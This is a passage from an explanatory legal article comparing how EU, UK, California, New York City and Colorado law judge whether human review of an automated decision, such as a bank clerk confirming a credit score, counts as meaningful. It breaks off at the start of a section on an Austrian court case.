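# Legal tests for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

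## What the law asks when a human takes part in an automated decision

Many laws restrict decisions that software makes about people without real human participation. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. These laws apply only above a certain degree of automation, so an organisation can often avoid them by adding a person to the process. Regulators and courts therefore need a way to tell whether that person takes a real part in the decision, which is usually called meaningful human involvement.

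Suppose a bank receives a loan application online. A scoring model analyses the applicant's income, debts and payment history and recommends refusal. The recommendation appears on a clerk's screen, the clerk clicks "confirm", and the applicant receives a refusal a moment later.

If the clerk took a meaningful part in the refusal, a person made the decision with the help of a computer, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If the clerk's click was a formality, the decision was solely automated, and the bank needs one of a few legal grounds for deciding this way. The bank must also tell applicants that it does so, explain the logic involved and, in most cases, let them obtain a review by a person and contest the result. The GDPR's general rules on fairness, accuracy and lawful use of data apply either way.

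In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) discussed an example almost identical to the clerk's, in which a bank employee decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that computer recommendations can look rational or infallible, and that employees may follow them blindly or use them to reduce their own responsibility. The study also argued that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or only partly automated. Article 22, however, treats the two very differently.

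That difference is older than the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right, which the GDPR kept.

### The word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives the "data subject", the person the data are about, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The right covers a decision that "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

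Article 22 therefore applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The loan case meets the first and third conditions, because a refusal is a decision and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The dispute is about whether the refusal was based "solely" on automated processing.

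The GDPR does not define "solely" in Article 22. Read literally, the word would make the article very easy to avoid, because a single click by one employee is some human contribution. Regulators instead use the reading in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of EU data protection authorities, issued the guidelines and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

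The Working Party began with the plain meaning of a solely automated decision, which is one with no human involvement, and then set out what counts as involvement. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, here the bank) "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the person who exercises it should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider "all the relevant data".

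Under this formula, the clerk's click does not by itself show meaningful involvement. A clerk whose software offers no way to depart from the score lacks authority. One who may depart from it but does not know what it measures probably lacks competence, and one who sees the score without the application behind it has not considered all the relevant data. Each of these clerks is performing a token review, more often called rubber-stamping.

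In this formula, authority and competence concern what a reviewer could do, but "actual influence" seems to concern what happened. Suppose a clerk who has the power to change each result reads every file with care and confirms 500 recommendations in a row because all 500 were sound. The Working Party did not discuss such a case. Its word "routinely" suggests that it had in mind people who apply a score without examining it, and the more sensible reading is that the careful clerk's involvement counts as meaningful, since a different file would have led to a different answer. But a careless clerk could leave the same record of 500 confirmations, and much of the later argument about evidence comes from this difficulty.

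The Working Party also gave an example of sufficient human involvement, in which an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. This implies that the reviewer should consider more than the score, though the Working Party did not say how much more.

Adding a human to take a decision outside Article 22 is not in itself an evasion. The Working Party told controllers that, if no exception applies, they could significantly increase the level of human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated. The bank may therefore lawfully employ the clerk for this purpose, provided the clerk does the work.

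The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The bank therefore has to get the clerk's role right before it sends the first refusal, rather than wait for an applicant to object.

Such guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority on interpreting the GDPR. National authorities still treat the formula as their common starting point. For example, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), builds on the same passage.

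The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a provision on when they are allowed. It would also let a controller rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, in the EDPB-EDPS (2026) joint opinion, wanted to retain the prohibition in principle, as did the Council Presidency in a compromise text explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating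 stance* (2026), reported that three-way negotiations between the EU institutions come next, so the existing text stands for now. The dispute is mainly about when a solely automated decision is lawful, so it will still be necessary to determine which decisions are solely automated, whatever the outcome.

### Involvement before the decision and intervention after it

The GDPR also provides for human intervention after a decision, which is often confused with meaningful human involvement in making it. Where a controller relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", along with the chance to express a view and contest the decision. A human intervenes under this safeguard only if the person asks, and the original decision still counts as solely automated. Meaningful human involvement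 is part of making the decision and comes before it takes effect.

The two roles require nearly the same skills but differ in when the reviewer gets involved and in the legal result. For intervention on request, too, the Article 29 Working Party wanted a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including any further information from the person affected.

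Suppose the bank now takes the clerk out of the first stage. The software refuses applicants at once, and a well-trained team reconsiders the case of anyone who asks. In one month the software refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them ask for a review, and the team reverses 15 refusals. All 1,000 decisions were solely automated, because nobody looked at 960 of the cases and the team reviewed the other 40 only after the applicants had been refused. The bank therefore needs an exception under Article 22(2) for each decision. A good appeals team helps the bank meet its duties under Article 22(3), but later review does not take the original refusals out of Article 22.

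The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached the same conclusion about a similar bank in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). In its example, a profiling system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concluded that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. It also said occasional spot checks would not be enough, because no human would have been involved in the unchecked decisions.

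When a rejected applicant complains, the bank may reply that a clerk has already reviewed the application, so there is no right to another review. This is wrong if the clerk only clicked "confirm". The rejection was then solely automated, and where the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant still has a right to a first real review. If the clerk did weigh the application, Article 22(3) gives no right to another review, even if the rejection was a poor decision. The applicant would have to use other means, such as the general right to have inaccurate data corrected or the bank's complaints procedure.

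As a result, someone turned down by a hasty but genuine reviewer may have less access to a second look than someone turned down by a machine. Applicants therefore have a reason to argue that the clerk's involvement was not meaningful, and banks have a reason to argue that it was.

### The Dutch and British guidance

WP251 has only a few sentences on what a reviewer must be and do. Two regulators have since written much more detailed documents, which differ in legal standing.

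The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) came first and was issued for consultation in March 2025. Despite its title, it mainly covers human involvement under Article 22(1) and the matching rule for law enforcement. The authority did not write it to address intervention under Article 22(3), but said its points are also relevant there. It drew on WP251, academic literature, some court decisions and the experience of its own staff, and discussed the text with other European authorities. The document has four headings (human, technology and design, process, and governance), each with questions that organisations can ask themselves. On 31 July 2025, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a notice on a Dutch government website, announced the guidelines that resulted from the consultation.

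The Dutch authority called its consultation text a tool and expressly not a checklist, because the circumstances of each case are decisive. The text does not bind courts, but the authority also enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands, so an organisation that ignores the guidance takes a risk. Such guidance could become rarer, because the Presidency of the Council of the EU proposed in its April 2026 compromise that national authorities refrain from adopting guidelines on matters the EDPB has already addressed. Human involvement is arguably one of those matters, since the EDPB has endorsed WP251.

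The ICO's text applies to the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR. On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 there, and the statute itself now includes the term "meaningful human involvement". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) describes the draft as the ICO's first detailed interpretation of these changes and quotes the ICO's summary that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". For a British bank, then, whether the clerk's involvement counts as meaningful will often determine which safeguards the applicant is owed, and less often whether the bank may automate the decision at all.

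The draft dates from 31 March 2026, and ICO (2026) gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. It is not yet final, and *Technology*, the ICO's list of guidance in development, gives winter 2026 for the final version. The ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The old guidance remains available until the new text is ready, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The draft is good evidence of how the regulator reads the new provisions, but its details may still change. Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* describes a separate statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions as part of the regulator's workplan.

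### The order of the questions

A regulator examining the loan clerk's case would first check the statute's threshold. Not every law is limited to "solely" automated decisions, so the clerk's involvement may exempt the bank from one law but not another. The regulator would then ask when the outcome is settled. If the score has in practice already decided the loan, an issue the Court of Justice ruled on in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, even a diligent clerk's later review may come too late.

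The regulator would examine the clerk's role only after that. It would ask whether the clerk could refuse to follow the score without needing permission or fearing a penalty, whether they understood what the score meant and saw the file behind it, and how long they spent on each application. A clerk may pass on all of these points and still miss the model's mistakes, so the regulator would also ask how often reviewers in that position catch them. Finally, it would ask who has to prove that the review was real and which records would show it. The same sequence of questions applies to a driver who loses access to a ride-hailing platform, a visa applicant whom an algorithm has sorted into a slow queue, and a user who appeals against the removal of a post.

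## Which legal threshold applies: from "solely automated" to "substantial factor"

Lawmakers disagree about how much automation should trigger regulation, so a bank that puts a clerk between its scoring model and its loan applicants may fall outside one statute but remain subject to another. The EU and the UK restrict only decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part, and California's threshold is nearly the same. New York City and Colorado also cover some tools that advise a human decision-maker. These broader laws still need a minimum threshold, because almost every office decision now involves a computer.

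### "Solely" in the EU and the UK

Read literally, the GDPR's phrase "based solely on automated processing" sets the narrowest of these thresholds. Regulators widened it, though only in guidance, by treating decisions with token human review as solely automated. The UK has now enacted a version of that interpretation.

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR used the same phrase as the EU version, as the law firm Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* shows. Parliament replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Because of the words "in the taking of", a clerk who first sees a refusal after the bank has sent it does not count as involved.

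Article 22A also requires anyone judging the clerk's involvement to consider, among other things, how far the bank used profiling to reach the decision. A credit score is a form of profiling, so a bank must take into account how heavily its clerks rely on the score. However, the article sets no percentage, and heavy reliance on profiling does not by itself rule out meaningful involvement.

Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the same phrase for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but it covers only decisions with an adverse effect, a limit that Article 22A doesn't have. Under the same part of the act, a police force may withhold the usual safeguards, such as telling the person about the decision, if it needs to for a listed reason such as protecting an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

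Both sets of provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so a loan refused the day before still falls under the old Article 22.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", but Article 22D of the UK GDPR and section 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* let the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The Secretary of State could declare, for example, that a clerk who sees only a score is never meaningfully involved, or that a clerk who spends a minute on each file always is. Such regulations could give banks certainty about common arrangements, but they could also let a government weaken the protection without a new act. Article 22 of the EU GDPR contains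 no comparable power.

In the EU, the Digital Omnibus that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing" but change the conditions under which a controller may take such decisions. A bank clerk's involvement in a loan decision would be judged by the same test as before. The bank would have less reason to employ the clerk, however, because a wider contract exception would reduce its need to keep its loans out of Article 22. The EU institutions have yet to agree on the proposal, so it is not law.

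### California's "substantially replace"

California's privacy agency wrote the state's rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). They regulate automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) when a business uses it for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a job or a home. Section 7001(e) defines ADMT as technology that handles personal information and relies on computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking".

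A business "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking only when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement", so the definition may not cover a clerk who nearly always follows the score. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

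A reviewer must meet all of these requirements. If an experienced loan officer with full authority never opens the file, they have not reviewed the other relevant information, so the scoring model remains ADMT. The test resembles the European one, which also covers authority, competence and relevant data, but California's test is part of a binding regulation.

The agency's November 2024 draft would have gone much further, covering technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisionmaking, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. The draft would have covered a credit score that a clerk gave more weight than anything else, no matter how carefully the clerk read the file. In May 2025 the agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", so the tool fell outside the rules if the clerk met the test for human involvement.

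The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which records comments on the revised text and the agency's replies, shows that the change satisfied neither side completely. Some commenters welcomed the narrower definition, but others said it still covered ordinary software that businesses had used for decades, such as hiring platforms and inventory systems. One argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. The agency replied that the CCPA's instruction to regulate ADMT was not limited to "solely" automated decisions.

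Businesses also objected to the duty to review "relevant" information. They thought a reviewer might never finish if every relevant fact counted, and proposed "necessary" instead. Some wanted to test whether the reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without a duty to look at each one. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both proposals, the second of which might have let a capable reviewer look at only a few results. It kept its wording but said that a reviewer does not have to analyse "all" information.

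Critics on the other side argued that the change from "facilitate" to "replace" let businesses get by with the bare minimum of human involvement. They pointed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, and to reviewers without the expertise to question it. They asked the agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time", and to make developers give reviewers a thorough description of the system's logic. The agency declined, saying that the definition was already a "performance-based standard" and that the duty to analyse the output "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

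That reply could help an applicant, because it implies that a clerk with too little time to analyse a file has not been involved at all. But the agency put it in a response to a comment and left the word "time" out of the rule, so a compliance officer who reads only section 7001(e) will not find it. A court may still treat the reply as evidence of what the agency meant.

The agency also said its approach was consistent with those of the EU and Colorado. This is fair for the EU but much harder to accept for Colorado, whose legislature had already chosen a threshold that could apply even when a human was involved.

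The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules exclude some everyday tools, such as calculators, unless they replace human decisionmaking. One commenter argued that a decision based solely on a calculator should stay outside the rules even if it was unwise. The agency disagreed, because a business could then avoid the rules by using a listed tool to make the decision. The agency also refused to exempt keyword searches that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The rules apply to a search, as to any other technology, if it makes a significant decision without human involvement.

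The ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give notice beforehand, answer requests for information about how the technology worked and normally let people opt out. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business may offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out if the reviewer has authority to overturn the decision.

This appeal is a form of human intervention on request, separate from the human involvement in section 7001(e). If a clerk takes a real part before the decision, the model is not ADMT and none of these duties arise. Having a clerk hear appeals replaces only the opt-out, so the lender must still provide the notice and the information.

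### New York City's weighting test

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion tools to commission a bias audit and notify candidates. The law applies where a tool's score, classification or recommendation is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Because of the word "assist", the law can cover a tool even when a human makes the decision.

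The city's consumer and worker protection department then defined the phrase much more narrowly in its rules. A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The weighting test is easy to apply where an employer uses numbers. Suppose a company gives an automated score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and work history 25%. The score has the largest weight, so the law covers the tool. If the company moves five points from the score to the interview, the interview has the largest weight and the law no longer covers the tool. The score still makes up more than a third of the total, though, and will often determine which of two similar candidates is chosen.

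Most hiring managers read a CV with a score beside it and form an impression, and the rules provide no method for working out how much each part counted. The employer is usually in the best position to say how much the score counted, and has an interest in saying that it counted for less than something else. Critics who wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency alleged that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around Local Law 144. They warned that California's revised definition could allow the same thing, and asked for one that also covered systems that assist a human.

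### Colorado from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act had the widest threshold. It treated a system as "high-risk" if the system made a consequential decision or was "a substantial factor" in making one. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes the act as the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems.

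The act, which never took effect, defined "substantial factor" in a way that was easier to meet than the phrase suggests. An output was a substantial factor if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Almost any credit score that a clerk looked at would have qualified, including one that the clerk considered and then set aside.

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it repeals and reenacts the 2024 provisions with new requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a move from regulating high-risk AI to requiring transparency, documentation and consumer rights for ADMT. Colorado defines ADMT more broadly than California does,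 because the technology need only produce an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), most of the duties now arise only where ADMT "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in making the decision, and it must also affect the outcome. It may do so by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. The definition excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

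An analysis published by Mondaq of the working group proposal behind this wording called it a higher bar than "substantial factor". The main difference is that in 2024 it was enough that a score could have changed the result, whereas the new act requires that the score did affect it. If the clerk reads a low score, finds that it rests on someone else's debts and approves the loan, the score falls under the 2024 definition but probably not the 2026 one.

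The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Software that puts an applicant's payslips in date order is therefore not ADMT. A program that writes a summary of the file is harder to classify. The draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) treat an opinion or characterisation as an inference, which can be the kind of output the act regulates. A summary that lists three late payments is probably still excluded, but one that calls the applicant's finances precarious arguably does more than summarise.

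In the Colorado act, "meaningful human review" is a remedy that a consumer may request after an adverse outcome, and the organisation must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not "default to the system output". These requirements do not determine whether the act applied to the original decision, though a European reader might assume they do because they have much in common with the European test for involvement.

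### How much influence counts as material

The act lets Colorado's attorney general clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, put two versions out for comment.

Under Standard 1, the wider version, an output was trivial only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and a factor did not become trivial merely because others mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output was trivial if it was "not a substantial factor", which could be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 reused the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act, where it had brought nearly every advisory score under the law, but here it would exclude many of them.

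Both versions presumed that an output such as a score or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The presumption also covered an output that screened the data the decision-maker saw. The versions differed in what an organisation had to show to rebut the presumption.

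Under Standard 1, an organisation could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, or never saw it, or that a documented rule settled the case, such as a minimum grade for university admission. Under Standard 2, it could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the authority and subject knowledge to base a decision on it. An organisation whose clerk reads every file with the score already on the screen would have difficulty under Standard 1 but a good chance under Standard 2.

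Industry had pressed for a narrower rule from the start. The trade association CCIA (2026) complained that any "non-de minimis factor" was a significantly lower threshold than California's. The department moved toward a narrower rule in its interim draft of 6 October, which adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw welcomed that choice but objected that the presumption, which the draft kept, confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the tool on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption.

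This objection has some merit. Suppose each application has a right answer under the bank's lending policy, and the clerk and the model each find it 99% of the time, with unrelated errors. They would agree in about 98 of 100 cases even if the clerk never looked at the score. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of influence.

That argument supports letting the bank rebut the presumption more than it supports abolishing it. The bank designed the process and can record what the clerk thought and when, while the applicant sees only a refusal. Crenshaw proposed removing the consistency trigger and making the decision-maker's authority, understanding and independent review the test itself. Colorado's threshold would then closely resemble California's, even though Colorado's statute is worded more broadly.

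Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called for them jointly with two other groups and testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The department had said it could still change the rules after the hearing.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

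### One clerk under each law

Suppose a lender's clerk reads each application with the credit score already on the screen, without first writing down a view. The clerk understands the score, has authority to depart from it and does so in 2 of 100 cases.

| Law | Operative words | Result for the 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably outside, if the clerk's reading could have changed the result. The 98 agreements do not prove a token review. |
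| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Probably outside, but the lender must consider how far it relied on profiling, and a minister may settle such cases by regulation. |
| California, section 7001(e) | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Probably outside, because the clerk meets the requirements for human involvement. |
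| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Not applicable to loans. In a similar hiring process, inside if the score outweighs every other criterion. |
| Colorado, 2026 act | "non-de minimis factor" that "affects the outcome" | Presumed inside for the 98 decisions that match the score. The lender could probably rebut this under Standard 2, with more difficulty under Standard 1. No presumption for the other 2. |
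| Colorado, 2024 act (never in effect) | "substantial factor" | Inside for all 100, because the score assisted the clerk and could have altered each outcome. |

These results assume that the clerk reads and weighs the files. If the clerk only opened them and clicked through, the results under European, British and Californian law would change, and the lender would lose its best rebuttal in Colorado.

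Whether these laws apply also depends on more than the degree of automation. California's rules cover businesses above certain sizes, or those that earn most of their revenue from personal data, while Colorado's act has no such limit and includes nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's act also covers data sets that are exempt in California. This matters to lenders because the CCPA exempts personal information already governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Many ordinary consumer loans may therefore fall outside the Californian rules, however much or little a person was involved in the decision.

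California's rules apply to the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado's also apply to a price or other term that is likely to materially limit a person's access. A score that leads to a prohibitive interest rate may therefore fall under Colorado's rules even if the lender doesn't refuse the loan.

### What each design rewards

A threshold that covers only solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. A lender that employs a competent reviewer avoids the restrictions, and its applicants gain a person who may notice a case of mistaken identity. But lenders could also try to avoid the restrictions by employing a reviewer in name only, so the benefit to applicants depends on whether regulators can tell the difference.

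If the model undervalues applicants from a particular district and the clerk has no way of seeing this, the clerk may assess every file honestly and still pass the bias on. Under a narrow threshold, those applicants lose the protections for automated decisions because a person read their files. General data protection and discrimination law still applies, but the applicants may never learn that a model contributed to the refusal.

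A wide threshold is harder to avoid by adding a clerk to the process. In Colorado, if a score materially influenced a decision to refuse an applicant, the applicant must receive a description of the score's role within 30 days and may ask for the data to be corrected and for a human review. Employing a clerk does not by itself remove these rights. EU lawmakers have used both wide and narrow thresholds. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means, while the Platform Work Directive also covers systems that merely support decisions about workers.

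A wide threshold is hard to apply because somebody has to decide how much influence is enough. A regulator can check whether a clerk had authority and opened the file, but it cannot directly observe how far a number on the screen shaped the clerk's opinion, and the clerk may not know either. New York City chose to compare the weights given to each factor, which works badly where nobody assigned any. Colorado's rebuttable presumption is more practical because it makes the organisation produce evidence about its own process.

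Colorado's choice of Standard 2 nevertheless narrows the difference between the two designs. A lender could rebut Colorado's presumption by showing that a knowledgeable clerk with authority examined other information and that this information supported the outcome. Much the same facts, apart from the support for the outcome, keep a model outside California's definition. If the final rules keep Standard 2, lenders will benefit from adding a capable reviewer in Colorado too, and applicants will keep the wider protection mainly where the lender cannot document what its clerk did.

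Legislatures set these thresholds in different places partly because the consequences of crossing them also differ. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies, and it would be hard to extend that ban to every score a clerk consults. Colorado mostly requires notices, explanations and a review of the decision, which a lender can provide while still using advisory tools.

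## Finding the point at which the outcome is fixed

Most organisations reach a decision in several steps, and a person may take part in only one of them. A lender might buy credit scores from an agency, use its own software to reject 400 of 1,000 applicants, and pass the other 600 to a clerk. The clerk can then affect the outcome only for those 600. A regulator therefore has to check who is rejected at each stage and whether a person considered them first.

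An early stage can also settle the outcome without removing any applicants. If the clerk refuses nearly every applicant with a low score, the score more or less decides the outcome for those applicants. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) gave the leading judgment on this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives its business customers information on people's creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, assuming that people with similar characteristics behave alike.

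A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

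OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could already be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it could.

Article 22(1) has three conditions. On the first, the Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It found the second condition met because SCHUFA's activity was undisputedly profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described the score as produced automatically. On the third, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) where the score plays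 "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles a person subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might have had a claim against the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the final decision.

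Under the judgment, a credit score on which lenders draw strongly is lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible basis for an exception was a provision of the German data protection act, and it seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### What the bank employee's discretion is worth

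SCHUFA's customers were formally free to lend to someone with a poor score, but the score still fell within Article 22. The Court assessed automation at the point when SCHUFA produced the score, before any bank employee had seen the case. It considered the bank's conduct only to judge how heavily the score affected the applicant. Employees' discretion therefore seems to take a score outside Article 22 only if they use it, or weigh other information, enough that the score no longer determines the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the wider problem as one in which the law assumes a human decision but a machine directs it.

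One refused loan may involve two decisions, the agency's score and the bank's refusal. If the bank's clerk reads every file, understands the score and departs from it in 2 of 100 cases, the bank's refusals are probably human decisions. But if nearly everyone with a low score is still turned down, the agency's score may itself be a solely automated decision. The agency would then need an exception under Article 22(2) even though the bank would not. The Court did not explicitly describe this combination, but it follows fairly naturally from treating the score as a separate decision.

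### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no percentage. It referred to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, to a "determining role" and to refusal in "almost all cases", and these expressions are not equivalent. German was the language of the case, and the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". Someone who reads only the English version might therefore set the threshold too low.

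An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result in SCHUFA depends on the referring court's factual finding about how often banks refuse applicants with low scores. A court that found that banks lent to a third of these applicants could follow SCHUFA and still reach the opposite result.

It is also unclear how a court should measure a bank's reliance on a score. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them have insufficient scores. The bank refuses 190 of those 200, but it also refuses 300 of the other 800 because of low income or missing documents. Its decision matches the score in 690 of the 1,000 cases, or 69%, but it refuses 95% of the people with insufficient scores. The Court's reasoning points to the second figure, since it asked what happens to a person whose score is insufficient. A bank that reports only its overall agreement rate could therefore make the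 score look much less decisive than it is for people with insufficient scores.

Even if a lender refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, the score may not have caused the refusals, since those applicants may also have low incomes. The Court did not have to settle this, because the question it received included the premise that the lender drew strongly on the score.

The test also makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another treats the same score as a minor factor, the agency may be making a solely automated decision in the first case but not in the second. It may not know how a given customer uses the score. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (legal protection against risk profiling), reads SCHUFA as depending on how the score affects the recipient's conduct. Çapkurt adds that applicants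 and courts will struggle to establish this unless organisations disclose how they use the score.

Finally, the Court emphasised that the case involved three parties, namely the applicant, the agency and the bank. A bank that builds its own model can be expected to explain it, so the gap in protection is smaller than when the bank relies on an agency's score. SCHUFA alone did not make it obvious that the same test should apply when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it.

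### The Austrian jobseeker case

Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied the test to a single organisation. Its judgment, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), set aside a 2020 ruling by the lower Federal Administrative Court. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) traces the line from SCHUFA to this case.

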